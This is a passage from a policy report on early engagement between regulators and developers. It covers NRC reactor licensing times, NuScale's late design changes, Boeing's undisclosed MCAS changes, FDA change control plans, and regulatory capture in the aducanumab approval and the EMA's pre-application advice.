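The Kemmerer count of 15 topical reports comes from Wilson (2026), TerraPower's head of regulatory affairs, in *Licensing of the Natrium Reactor and Construction Update*. He also listed more than 60 early meetings, a readiness assessment, three technical reports and six white or information papers. He did not say how many of the topical reports the NRC had approved by the time TerraPower filed. At Hermes, most of the approvals came after filing, so the Kemmerer count could overstate how much the NRC staff had settled in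 advance.

Kovaleski reported in *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor* that NRC staff finished the Long Mott safety evaluation in October 2026, a month early. The Clinch River review probably finished early too. The NRC sent the review schedule to the Tennessee Valley Authority in July 2025, and a year later the project was no longer on the agency's list of applications under review.

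All five reviews with published times finished ahead of schedule, but the NRC set those schedules itself, and a cautious schedule can make a review look fast. The agency has started to correct for this by cutting at least 15 per cent from the time and resource estimates it publishes when it accepts an application. Future reviews may therefore beat their schedules by less, even if staff work just as quickly.

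### Counting from the first contact

Long Mott's safety review took about 17 months. The company filed in March 2025, as POWER's *NRC Clears Long Mott's Environmental Review on a Faster Path* noted, and received its permit on 9 November 2026, about 20 months later. The whole process took about eight years from the first contact in 2018, and the official safety review was less than a fifth of that.

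Hermes looks similar, since its 18-month review came at the end of about five years of contact with the NRC. Kemmerer's review also took 18 months, but the permit came in March 2026, two years after filing, and TerraPower had already spent several years preparing.

Early engagement did not necessarily delay these companies' applications by years, since X-energy, for example, had to design its reactor anyway. The dates can't show whether X-energy would have filed sooner if it had skipped some of the early work. A fair comparison with older reactors would also have to include the years before their applications.

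TerraPower still needs an operating licence in addition to its construction permit. It plans to apply by March 2028 and has already begun a second round of early meetings, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Developers, officials talk advanced reactor outlook with NRC*. If the NRC staff left difficult questions for the operating licence review, resolving them may use up some of the time saved on the construction permit.

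A faster permit also doesn't always mean a plant will start operating sooner. Dow has not decided whether to build Long Mott and expects to consider only a preliminary investment decision in 2027, so getting the permit a few months later might not have delayed the plant. TerraPower probably gained more from an early permit, since it had already broken ground on the non-nuclear part of its site.

### Staff hours and fees

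Since the NRC bills by the hour, its records should show whether early work reduces the total effort. But the NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025), which cover completed reviews, explicitly leave out pre-application work:

| Type of review | Average staff-hours | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Early site permit | 29,104 | 14,626 to 64,940 |
| Combined licence | 89,261 | 44,269 to 178,160 |
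| Design certification | 179,395 | 108,000 to 257,104 |

At the fiscal 2024 rate of $317 an hour, the average combined licence would cost about $28 million and the average design certification about $57 million, before any contractor fees.

Recent reviews have been much cheaper. Seven completed reviews averaged about 16 months, 18,000 staff-hours and $6.6 million, according to the NRC's July 2026 slides. Most of the difference probably comes from what the staff reviewed, since a construction permit for a small test reactor takes far less work to review than an application to certify a nearly complete commercial design.

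Fees for early engagement are harder to find. In *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (2015), Bradford, then head of the NRC branch for advanced reactors, reported that the developer of a small modular reactor had paid the NRC $4 million for several years of early contact. That was slightly more than 1 per cent of the roughly $300 million the developer had spent on the design by then.

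Four million dollars is also small next to the $50 million to $75 million that, according to Bradford, developers of large reactors had recently paid the NRC for certification. But it is more than half the $6.6 million average for the recent reviews. That comparison is rough, because prices have risen since 2015 and the developer was preparing a different kind of application. Still, for a small construction permit, pre-application work could be a large part of the regulator's total effort, and the published savings would not account for it.

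According to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026), fixed caps on its fees also took effect in October 2026 for requested work that ends in a safety evaluation. The caps should cover formal reviews and probably topical reports, but not white papers or meetings, which end in a letter or a summary. If so, the agency has a new financial reason to deal with hard questions in meetings before the developer files. Published costs could then fall further even if total work stayed the same.

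### How Kemmerer's schedule shrank

In May 2024, the staff scheduled 27 months for the Kemmerer review, and by the following summer they had cut one month. In a letter on 1 July 2025, they told TerraPower that they would finish in 19 months instead of 26, as ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported. They finished in 18. The change announced in July accounts for seven of the nine months saved, or six by the calendar, because the completion date moved from June 2026 to the end of December 2025.

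That letter came about five weeks after Executive Order 14300. By then, the NRC had had TerraPower's application for more than a year. The company's early engagement cannot explain why the schedule got shorter that summer, although it may have made the new date achievable.

According to Finan, much of the time was saved between the last two stages of the staff's safety evaluation. The staff write the evaluation in three stages. The draft contains their preliminary findings and may leave important questions open, the advanced version is nearly complete, and the final version supports the licensing decision. The original Kemmerer schedule allowed nine months between the advanced and final versions, mainly for managers and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to review the evaluation one after the other. The new schedule cut this to four months by having both review it at the same time,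 while the staff were finishing it.

Five of the eight months that Finan counted as saved came from changing the order of internal work. The Clinch River schedule shortened the same stage further, to one month. Finan attributed the Kemmerer change to the executive order, but thought good communication between TerraPower and the staff had helped make it possible. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance wants faster licensing, so it has an interest in presenting these changes as a success, but it gives early engagement less credit than TerraPower does.

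The resource figures also suggest that the staff mostly did the same work in less time. They finished Kemmerer in a third less time than planned, but used only 11 per cent fewer resources than estimated. If early engagement had made the review much easier, one would expect a larger saving in effort. However, the original estimate may already have allowed for some of that benefit, so the small saving is only weak evidence that the review didn't become much easier.

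### Other reasons for faster reviews

According to POWER's *A Historic First*, the NRC credited core review teams and extensive audits with helping to speed up the Kemmerer review by about nine months. The agency had been moving towards steadier teams for some time, and GAO's *NRC Needs to Take Additional Actions to Prepare to License Advanced Reactors* (2023) described dedicated teams that were meant to stay with an application throughout its review. Core teams, parallel reviews and the executive order can't each account for most of the nine months, and nobody has published a breakdown of how much time each saved.

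The Hermes 2 review took less work mainly because the NRC had already completed a formal review of a similar reactor, Kairos's first Hermes. The staff used about 60 per cent fewer resources than on the first review, and the environmental review took 2,421 hours instead of about 8,400. This is good evidence that reviewers work faster when they are familiar with a design, which is one of the main arguments for early engagement. But it does not show that meetings and white papers can produce the same familiarity as a full review.

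Other projects could also draw on earlier work. NuScale's US460 followed a full NRC review of the company's previous design, and Clinch River already had an early site permit. The Canadian regulator had been studying the Clinch River design, the BWRX-300, with the NRC since 2022. A Canadian official said this cooperation had cut Canada's review of the design from the typical 32 months to 26.

Comparisons of review times also depend on the type of approval. Westinghouse's AP1000 took 46 months to win its first design certification. Kemmerer took 18 months to get a construction permit, which, like the one for Hermes, did not approve the design. Finan called the difference substantial, though she had no other recent commercial construction permit for comparison. She also warned against using some of the longest reviews of the 2010s as a baseline, because several companies had slowed their own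 projects for business reasons.

TerraPower also gave the NRC less to review by separating the reactor from the molten-salt storage and generating equipment. Its chief executive estimated that about two-thirds of the site fell under Wyoming's oversight rather than the NRC's. For Long Mott, NRC staff could use a shorter environmental assessment instead of the full impact statement they wrote for Kemmerer.

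The quality of the application is harder to classify, because it could be a result of early engagement or a separate reason for the short review. Mondaq described TerraPower's application as thorough and said it needed no revision after filing. If the company learned what to include from its early meetings, the better application was part of the benefit of early engagement, and an analysis that treated application quality entirely as a rival explanation would underestimate that benefit. Early engagement deserves less credit if TerraPower would have written a good application anyway because it had money and experienced staff.

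The executive order cannot explain every early finish either. The Hermes and Hermes 2 reviews finished three and four months early, both before the order. These cases offer the strongest support for the view that early engagement helped, although Hermes 2 was largely a repeat of Hermes and the staff had approved few of the Hermes topical reports before Kairos filed.

### The credit given to early engagement

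The NRC and TerraPower both say early contact helped. According to Mondaq, the agency cited TerraPower's "frequent and productive engagements" with its staff, before and during the review, as one reason for the speed. Wilson told the commissioners in July 2026 that his company had held several training sessions for the staff, and that "the more they knew, the faster the reviews went".

The NRC and TerraPower were both close to the work, and their explanation makes sense, but each has a reason to praise the process. The NRC encourages early engagement, and TerraPower needs the same staff to review its operating licence. Neither has said how many months the early work saved. The NRC's statement also doesn't separate contact before filing from contact during the review, and a developer could have contact during the review without a pre-application programme.

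Early engagement probably both helped TerraPower get the original 27-month schedule and made it easier for the staff to meet a shorter one. The evidence does not show that it caused the whole cut from 27 months to 18.

### Staff losses and the risk of haste

The NRC is trying to work faster with fewer people. In the first nine months of fiscal 2026, 357 staff left and the agency hired 72. The gap narrowed in the third quarter, when 68 left and 55 joined, compared with 289 departures and 17 hires in the first half of the year. GAO found in 2023 that the NRC struggled to hire and keep the people it needed for advanced reactors and had no way to tell whether its recruitment incentives worked. The NRC expects more than 20 applications in the next two years.

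Losing reviewers could be especially damaging to early engagement. When TerraPower teaches a group of reviewers about its design, much of the benefit stays with those people. If they leave before the company files its next application, their replacements can read the meeting summaries and safety evaluations but will have to learn the rest again. Less of the early work can then carry over, even when the design stays the same. A long pre-application period makes this more likely because more reviewers will leave between the first meeting and the formal review.

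A second concern is that the staff may meet the deadlines by reviewing applications less closely. The NRC's advisory committee narrowed its work after the executive order. In slides from May 2026, the committee described its own reviews as more streamlined and more focused on safety, but this is a self-assessment. Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a think tank that wants efficient licensing, called for "narrowly targeted adjustments rather than sweeping change" while the agency prepares for a surge in applications. It was warning about disruption and did not report that any review was careless.

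The Kemmerer hours are mildly reassuring. They were 11 per cent below the estimate, and staff who had skipped large parts of the review would probably have used fewer still. But hours measure effort, not whether the reviewers found the important problems. A missed problem might not come to light until the operating licence review, or even until the reactor runs, so it is too early to say whether the NRC gave up any safety for the time it saved.

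### A comparison that could isolate the effect

The coming applications should allow a better test. Most will presumably get a schedule of 18 months or less, so the executive order would affect them all in much the same way. Researchers could compare reactors of similar size and novelty seeking the same type of permit, but whose developers did different amounts of early work. They would need to count staff-hours from the first meeting and measure the time from filing to permit. The official review time would probably be of little use, because reviews with the same deadline are likely to take similar amounts of time.

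Developers would still choose how much early work to do, so the comparison could exaggerate the benefit, as can happen when comparing drug companies that follow the FDA's advice with those that don't.

One way to reduce this problem is to compare subjects within a single application. Suppose a developer gets topical reports approved on its fuel and source term before filing, but leaves its accident analysis for the formal review. The same company prepared all three and faces the same deadline. Researchers could compare the hours staff spent on each subject, including the earlier hours on the topical reports, with an estimate staff made before anyone chose which subjects to review early. They need that estimate because developers often submit the hardest subjects first.

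When the NRC receives more topical reports than its specialists can review at once, it could group reports of similar difficulty and draw lots to decide which to review first. Some developers would then have an approved report by the time they filed their applications, and others would not, for reasons unrelated to their money or competence. Even 20 applications might supply enough reports for a useful comparison if the staff recorded their hours by subject from the start. Developers who lost the draw could fairly complain about the delay, so the NRC would probably have to limit the lottery to reports that would have waited anyway.

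## Design changes after the early review

Early review happens when a design is least settled, mostly for good reasons. A developer wants advice while changes are still cheap, usually before it has built or tested much. Testing then reveals which parts don't work, and the engineers change them. Some design drift is therefore normal, and a complete lack of changes after two years of tests would suggest that the testing wasn't demanding enough.

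After a change, the regulator's early findings may no longer fit the product. The developer may not tell the regulator about the change. The regulator may know about it but fail to reconsider its earlier conclusions. Or it may reconsider them properly, at great cost in staff time. NuScale's first reactor certification shows how expensive a proper reassessment can be. With the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA never got some of the documents it needed, and what some of its staff knew did not reach the colleagues who had to act on it. (A regulator can also undo early work by changing its own requirements, as the FAA did with Joby.)

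### NuScale's emergency cooling valves

Water circulates through the core of NuScale's small reactor without pumps. In an accident, emergency valves open so that water can keep cooling the core. If these valves opened by mistake at full pressure, they could themselves cause an accident. To prevent this, NuScale used an inadvertent actuation block valve, which holds an emergency valve shut until the pressure has fallen.

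The design NuScale described to NRC staff at its first pre-application meetings did not include the block valve. According to NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), the tests and engineering evaluations of the valve weren't available when NuScale applied for design certification in December 2016. The company instead ran tests during the formal review, which led to numerous changes in the valve system and to further analysis. As a result, both sides spent time and money they had not planned for.

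Like the valves, the piping design was unfinished when NuScale applied, so the company did the calculations while NRC staff were reviewing other chapters. Later changes and new analysis concerned the containment's response to certain accidents, unstable flow in the steam generators, and a possible leak through the system that monitors flammable gas. NuScale also changed the settings that trigger automatic reactor shutdown, and then had to reanalyse several accidents. Another problem was that the emergency cooling system, when it operated, could redistribute the neutron-absorbing boron in the water, and the nuclear reaction might restart.

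The staff tracked 29 "highly challenging issues" during the review. Only some of these arose from an incomplete design or missing evidence, so 29 is not a count of design changes. The staff thought the list had helped both sides concentrate on the hardest problems early. Even so, NuScale's answers on these issues were often late. The company had asked for 60 days to answer each written question, twice what the staff had proposed, and met that limit about 70 per cent of the time. Some late answers delayed the draft safety evaluation of important chapters, including those on accidents.

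The staff still finished in August 2020, within the planned 42 months, but the design changes added to their work. They spent many extra hours auditing new information and repeating their own calculations, and they exceeded their internal estimates. They later drew up new estimates for the final phases and kept to those. The NRC report doesn't include the number of hours the redesign took. NuScale put the cost of preparing its application and getting it through review at more than half a billion dollars, but that figure covers far more than redesign.

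NuScale blamed the NRC for part of the cost. It complained that the regulatory burden grew from one applicant to the next and asked for a formal way to appeal the staff's interpretations. The staff replied that applicants could already take disputes to senior managers or the commissioners. Senior leaders at the agency had to help settle one such dispute, over whether the safety analysis had to assume that the block valve might fail. So the valve would probably have taken a lot of effort even if NuScale had finished testing it before filing, although the two sides could have argued about it earlier.

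Early contact helped in other areas. NuScale sent the NRC a regulatory gap analysis in 2012 and used topical reports for novel features, and the staff say this work taught them about the design and resolved some important issues before filing. But the staff could not review a valve that wasn't yet in the design. This experience was one reason the NRC staff wrote their 2021 draft on early engagement.

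### How MCAS changed on the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them in a different position. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Preliminary Investigative Findings* (2020) explain that this made the aircraft less stable in certain flight conditions. To make it handle as the rules require, Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

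Boeing originally intended MCAS to work only at high altitude and to move the stabiliser by no more than 0.55 degrees. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and extended MCAS to relatively low altitudes and speeds. Pilots have less time to recover when the plane is closer to the ground.

Federal Register's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), the FAA's proposal for new disclosure rules, summarises several investigations. They generally concluded that Boeing had not told the FAA enough about this expansion. They also found that Boeing's safety assessments had underestimated the danger, and had considered what would happen if MCAS activated once by mistake but not if it kept activating.

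MCAS could do this because it might rely on a single sensor of the wing's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it. A House committee and a panel of aviation authorities thought Boeing should have classed MCAS failures as catastrophic. Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Boeing would have found it very hard to show this for a function that one faulty sensor could set off.

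On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both accidents, MCAS had acted on false data from one sensor. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash.

Less than a week later, the transportation secretary asked the department's Office of Inspector General (OIG) for a factual history of the certification. The OIG's report found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA about the changes to MCAS, including its greater power to lower the nose (AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020)).

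But Courthouse News reported that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the change. The agency's certification engineers, and the staff who approved the level of pilot training, told the inspector general that they had not known. These two groups most needed to know, because the engineers had to judge whether the system was safe and the training staff had to decide what pilots should learn about it.

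The engineers spoke to the inspector general after two fatal crashes, when it would have been damaging to admit that they had known. But the missing documents make their account more believable. It also fits the timing of the FAA's first detailed analysis of MCAS, which came in January 2019, more than two months after the Lion Air crash. Several certification engineers said this was the first time anyone had fully shown them how the system worked, according to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

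The Department of Transportation inspector general's second report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (February 2021), found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, as AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reported. This makes the failure more worrying, because it could happen again even if everyone followed the procedures. The FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft models, and the MAX was legally an amendment to the original 737 certificate. The inspector general also blamed gaps in communication and made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted.

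### The disclosure duties enacted in 2020

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under Section 105, the FAA must require companies that apply for, or already hold, a type certificate for a transport-category airplane to disclose "safety critical information." The requirement covers amended certificates, so it would have applied to the MAX. It doesn't cover supplemental certificates, a separate kind of approval for modifying an existing type.

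The law defines five categories of information. The last column of the table is this report's own interpretation of how they would have applied to MCAS.

| Information the company must submit | Would it have covered MCAS? |
|---|---|
| How any system works and can fail if it can control the airplane or change its path without a command from the crew | Yes, because MCAS moved the stabiliser by itself |
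| How the autopilot and autothrottle work and can fail | No, because MCAS belonged to neither |
| Failures that the company expects to be hazardous or catastrophic | Only if Boeing had judged the danger correctly |
| Poor handling that the airplane needs software to correct | Yes, because this was the reason for MCAS |
| Safety assessments of the automatic systems above, and of anything else whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic | Yes, because MCAS was an automatic system |

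The first category is probably the most useful because it depends on what the system does, not on how dangerous the company thinks it is. If the law had covered only failures the company considered serious, a company could have left out a danger it underestimated.

The company must also disclose any new information or design change that would "materially alter" what it has already submitted. It must disclose this to the FAA itself, even if the agency has delegated some of the review to the company's own staff, as it had at Boeing. The FAA has to set several milestones during certification to check whether a system has changed enough to count as novel or unusual. If it has, the FAA may impose a special condition, even if the two sides agreed on the certification basis years earlier.

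The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants*, a notice signed in March 2026, treats a change as material if it could affect the evidence that the design meets a requirement, an assumption behind the certification, or the FAA's decision about how closely to involve itself. The expansion of MCAS would very likely have met this test, because an assessment that assumes a small movement at high altitude is of little use for judging a much larger one near the ground.

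Under the notice, companies should report a change once it is more likely than not to be part of the final design, or once earlier information is no longer valid. This saves the FAA from reviewing changes that never happen. But a company may think for months that a change has a 40 per cent chance of going ahead, and the FAA would keep reviewing the old version during that time. After NuScale, the NRC advised applicants to disclose earlier, by listing everything still subject to change so that its staff can decide what to leave until later.

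The FAA has been slow to turn the law into binding rules. The March notice is interim guidance and says that it does not have the force of law. It replaced a 2025 notice that had lapsed a week earlier, and the first notice in the series dates from November 2023. In January 2024, the FAA proposed a rule that would require certification plans and give holders of existing certificates 90 days to disclose any safety information they knew of but had not reported. The March notice described this rulemaking as still under way. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026) showed no final rule on 15 September, although that page lists only recent documents. Manufacturers therefore still appear to be working from guidance they could decline to follow, almost six years after Congress acted.

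The FAA expects the rule to add little cost, because manufacturers already submit much of this information. Manufacturers may generally do so, but Boeing did not submit documents on the most important change to MCAS. The rule's main benefit may be that it requires companies to label safety-critical information and keep it up to date, which would make it harder for a change to remain known only to the flight-test staff.

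### Keeping track of what has changed

Reviewers can reuse an early finding only if they know which design it applies to. The developer and regulator can agree on a frozen baseline, a numbered version of the design that both keep on file. The developer can still change the product, but every early finding refers to the baseline. If NRC staff had recorded that their first opinion of NuScale's cooling system applied to a version without the block valve, anyone reading it later would have known to check the new valve.

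The baseline needs a change log. The NRC staff recommended that an applicant list, when it files, any changes that could affect what the two sides settled during early engagement. It should also list the remaining design work, tests and analysis, and say when the results will arrive. During the review, it should promptly report further changes and which subjects they affect. The staff should use the list to adjust their schedule and assign their people.

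The earlier model gives a rough idea of how much a log helps. Suppose reviewers spend their 60 early weeks on 20 subjects, three weeks on each, and the developer later changes two of them. If the log lists those two and nothing else is affected, carry-over is 0.9 and 46 reviewer-weeks of work remain after filing. Without a log, the reviewers must either check all 20 subjects again, which wastes much of the early work, or trust all 20 and miss two changes. Poor records can therefore do almost as much harm as a design that keeps changing.

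A log of design changes needs to record indirect effects as well as the changes themselves, because a change in one part can invalidate findings about another. If each of the two changes also affects three other subjects, reviewers have to redo eight of the 20. Carry-over then falls to 0.6, and the work left after filing rises from 46 weeks to 64.

Whether the regulator finds these knock-on effects depends partly on how it organises its staff. For NuScale, the NRC divided the work among specialist branches, and reviewers did not always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole reactor. For example, NuScale's reactor doesn't need safety-grade electric power to stay safe, but the staff couldn't confirm this from the electrical chapter alone. They first had to finish reviewing several other chapters, including those on accidents and engineered safety features.

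The staff recommended that a small team of specialists from different fields start work during pre-application engagement. The team would identify which parts of the design depend on each other and track changes after filing, so that it could adjust the review when something important changed. A team like this might also have helped the FAA with the MAX, because someone would have been responsible for telling the people deciding on pilot training what the flight-test staff knew.

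The NRC staff suggested matching the effort spent on a design change to its risk, since some changes don't need a new review. If a developer moves a bracket, for example, the regulator should be able to note the change and continue. The staff would still try to understand changes that matter little to safety, but without adding staff time or delays that their safety finding didn't require.

A reporting threshold can miss a series of small changes if each is compared only with the previous version. Suppose a manufacturer raises the limit on a function like MCAS from 0.55 to 2.5 degrees in four steps of about half a degree. If it must report any increase of more than one degree since the previous version, it never has to report. If it must report any increase of more than one degree from the frozen baseline, it has to report by the third step. This is another reason to keep the baseline fixed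 while the design changes.

Finally, the regulator can attach conditions to an early approval, as the NRC does with topical reports, but it can't use them to postpone evidence it needs for a safety finding. NuScale wanted the NRC to rely more on later quality checks and inspections to make up for missing design detail and test data. The staff saw merit in this and had already done it in some areas, but said they had to reach a safety finding when they certified the design. For example, an inspector can check later that a builder has installed a valve correctly, but the staff need to know before certification that the valve will work.

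All of these remedies depend on developers being honest about late changes, and a regulator can discourage that honesty. The NRC's offer of a shorter schedule applies only if the developer makes no substantive changes after filing, so a developer that discovers a fault late has some reason to play it down. A regulator would probably do better to treat changes that the developer had listed as possible more leniently than those it had not mentioned. The developer would then benefit from admitting early what it didn't yet know.

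### Approving future changes in advance

Makers of medical devices that use AI often expect to retrain their software after it goes on sale. Under the FDA's ordinary rules, each significant change to a device can require a new submission. Since December 2022, federal law has let the agency approve some of these changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA accepts the plan when it reviews the device, the maker can later make the changes described in it without a new submission.

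Under the FDA's guidance, a company's plan should describe each planned change, set out a protocol for developing and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells software to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and wants to retrain it on images from more types of scanner. The plan would specify where the new images will come from, how the company will keep training and test images separate, how accurate the new version has to be, and how users will be told about the update. If the retrained software is less accurate than agreed, the company can't release it under the plan.

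Caption Guidance was an early example. This software helps medical staff, including nurses who aren't ultrasound experts, take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the law changed, and later drew attention to the maker's use of a change control plan. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires a protocol that defines how large a future change would have to be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and that includes the tests and pass marks for smaller changes. The maker and the agency so settle the threshold for a new review before anyone knows what the updated software will look like.

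The plan covers only changes that the maker can describe and test in advance and that stay within the device's intended use. The X-ray company could plan for new scanners, but it couldn't use the same plan to start detecting lung cancer. Changing the plan itself would generally require another submission. Frontier model developers would find such a plan much harder to write, because a model's abilities can change between checkpoints in ways nobody intended.

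The arrangement also puts a lot of trust in the maker, which tests the new version and decides whether it has passed, usually without the FDA seeing the results before release. The agency can require the maker to notify it if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan, but by then patients may already have been affected. The law offers one protection against gradual drift. When a company seeks 510(k) clearance by comparing a new device with one that has a change control plan, it must use the version the FDA reviewed, not one updated later under the plan.

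## Regulatory capture and the advantage of established firms

Years of early contact may change how reviewers judge a product, even if the product itself stays the same. They may start to see the design as partly their own, or get used to hearing about it only from the company. The worst outcome is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the firms it regulates instead of the public's. Early contact may also give established firms an unfair advantage, since a company that has dealt with an agency for decades can probably make better use of a meeting than a start-up.

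### How close contact can bias a decision

One source of bias is the reviewer's own advice. Suppose she tells a drug company to run its trial for 12 months, and three years later new research suggests that it should have lasted 24. Rejecting the trial would mean admitting that her advice was wrong, which she may be reluctant to do even if she owes the company nothing.

Reviewers also depend on the company for knowledge. The people who understand a new reactor or drug best usually work for the firm that invented it, and they choose what to show the regulator and how to explain it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, industry knows more than the regulator, and a few firms hold most of the resources, as in AI. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) raises a similar worry about government institutes that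 work closely with AI developers.

The more familiar concern is money, since a reviewer may hope to work for the company one day and the agency may need the industry's fees. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover about 100 per cent of its budget from fees, apart from some excluded items, according to its fees page. This makes it dependent on the industry as a whole, but doesn't obviously favour lenient reviews, because the NRC bills by the hour and earns less from a quick approval than a slow one.

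Finally, early meetings usually have no opposing party. At an NRC licensing hearing, an opponent with a right to take part can challenge the company's analysis. An FDA Pre-Submission meeting includes no such opponent, so a weak argument may go unchallenged for months.

These biases need different remedies. A rule against taking industry jobs, for example, does nothing about a reviewer's attachment to her own advice.

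### Telling capture from learning

Regulators are supposed to learn from companies, so a reviewer who changes her mind after a meeting has not necessarily been captured. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture as "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms", which is broad enough to include a company correcting an agency's calculations. Engstrom (2013) points out that capture through ideas starts to look like ordinary debate, and that people can present almost any policy as in the public interest.

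Established firms can get better treatment even without capture. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) modelled a regulator that is learning about a drug. At each point it can approve the drug or keep studying it, under political pressure that varies over time. Some patient groups in the model are better organised than others, but all companies are equally organised politically. Firms that submit more applications can still expect faster approval and a higher chance of getting it, even if their reputation for safety is below the industry average. The first firms to treat a disease can also expect shorter reviews than firms that enter later.

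Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues' *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* offers two explanations for the advantage of early entrants: capture and "consumer co-optation". Co-optation presumably works through patients, who have less reason to press for a second drug once they have a first. The paper's model predicts this advantage even when the later drug is better, so patients can lose out even if the regulator has no wish to help the first company.

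This makes capture hard to prove from approval times alone. Carpenter and Moss (2014) say in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that researchers have substantial difficulty showing that capture exists and how far it goes. They also distinguish strong capture, where regulation does the public net harm, from weak capture, where it helps the public less than it could, and they suspect that the strong form is much rarer. An early review programme could therefore suffer from some undue influence and still be worth having.

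The outcome alone often can't settle the question, so it helps to look at how the agency treated people who disagreed. The review of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab left an unusually detailed record of this.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that reduces amyloid plaque, a build-up of protein in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two phase 3 trials because an independent committee's analysis suggested they were unlikely to meet their main goal. Biogen then hoped to show a benefit through further analysis of the unfinished trials.

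*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) describes what happened next, based on an 18-month investigation by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce. At a conference in May 2019, Biogen's head of research discussed the results with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office. Dunn suggested a formal meeting, which took place on 14 June. There, the two sides agreed to analyse the data together in a working group.

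Over the following year, FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, including more than 40 working-group meetings. Nobody knows the true total, because the FDA did not keep a clear record. An FDA reviewer told the investigators that Biogen kept the records of the working-group meetings and emailed them to the agency. The investigators also found 66 calls and email exchanges that neither side had formally recorded.

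Some of the FDA's statisticians disagreed with their colleagues in neuroscience. At an internal meeting in September 2019, one statistician concluded that the data did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked. The working group stopped inviting the statisticians around October, after they had raised their concerns. It therefore lost its main internal critics about nine months before Biogen completed its application in July 2020.

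The FDA then prepared to consult an advisory committee of outside experts. For these meetings, the agency and the company normally write separate briefing documents. This time they wrote one together, which the FDA had done only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. FDA staff asked Biogen to move an FDA-written paragraph into the company's section. The statisticians found out about the joint document two or three days before their comments were due, at least a month after drafting had started.

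On 6 November 2020, none of the committee's 11 members recommended approval, even after reading the document. The FDA's own review later found that the document had seemed to favour approval and had not given the statisticians' view equal weight.

The FDA considered ordinary approval until 7 April 2021, when a council of senior staff responded unfavourably to the idea. Three weeks later, the FDA told Biogen that it would use accelerated approval, which can rely on a surrogate measure, in this case the reduction in plaque. It had never asked the advisory committee about this route. On 7 June it approved the drug for anyone with Alzheimer's, although Biogen had tested it only in people with mild disease. Three committee members resigned in protest, and the FDA narrowed the label a month after the approval.

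By then the FDA had reviewed its own conduct, following complaints from the consumer group Public Citizen. The review, completed a week before the approval, found that the contact before filing had been appropriate because patients badly needed a treatment. But it found that the collaboration had "exceeded the norm in some respects" and that the joint document was a mistake given how strongly FDA offices disagreed.

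Congressional investigators were more critical, calling the collaboration on the document inappropriate and saying the FDA had failed to follow its own record-keeping procedures. They wanted the agency to record all substantive contact with companies and set rules for joint briefing documents. The FDA told them that talks between staff and companies at conferences were common and that its work with Biogen was consistent with its public health mission. It did not dispute the need for better records, but in August 2022 it was still carrying out its own review's recommendations.

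The FDA's defence is weakest on timing. In its review, the agency justified the extra effort partly by citing Dunn's view that one of the trials might be "a home run". But it had agreed to the working group in June 2019, when its officials were still saying they needed more analysis. They did not have satisfactory answers to major questions until late September.

In this case, reviewers depended on a company for information and then worked without their main critics. Dunn's office may also have become attached to a project it had spent a year on, though it is hard to know. The House report's main findings include no accusation that an official acted for money or a future job. The FDA may simply have badly wanted to help patients who had few options, which is close to what Carpenter's model would predict. The evidence for reducing plaque looked stronger in September 2022, when Biogen and its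 partner Eisai reported that a similar drug, lecanemab, had slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people. But that result came too late to justify the FDA's handling of aducanumab.

### The European inquiry into early advice

Before any of this happened, a similar risk led Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU bodies, to open an inquiry in July 2017 into the advice that the EMA gives companies before they apply. She was concerned that the same experts could help a company design a trial and later assess the results. Companies had received pre-application advice on about two-thirds of the medicines for which they applied.

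The EMA appoints two experts, called coordinators, to lead the work on each request for advice. After the company applies, the EMA appoints two lead assessors to evaluate the medicine. The European Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR*, issued in July 2019, reports that in about 10 per cent of evaluations in 2017 and 2018, one of the lead assessors had also been one of the coordinators. In one case each year, both had. The EMA's own staff already worked on either advice or evaluation, so only the outside experts did both.

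The EMA replied that committees made the final decisions and that experts in some fields were scarce. Most national regulators and industry groups agreed, and also thought that using the same experts made the agency more consistent. Civil society groups and academics feared that an expert might stick to earlier advice to protect her reputation, even if the evidence had changed.

The EMA also said that 15 per cent of companies that followed its advice had failed to win approval, compared with 25 per cent of all applicants. These figures can't show whether the advice improved the trials or whether assessors favoured trials that followed it.
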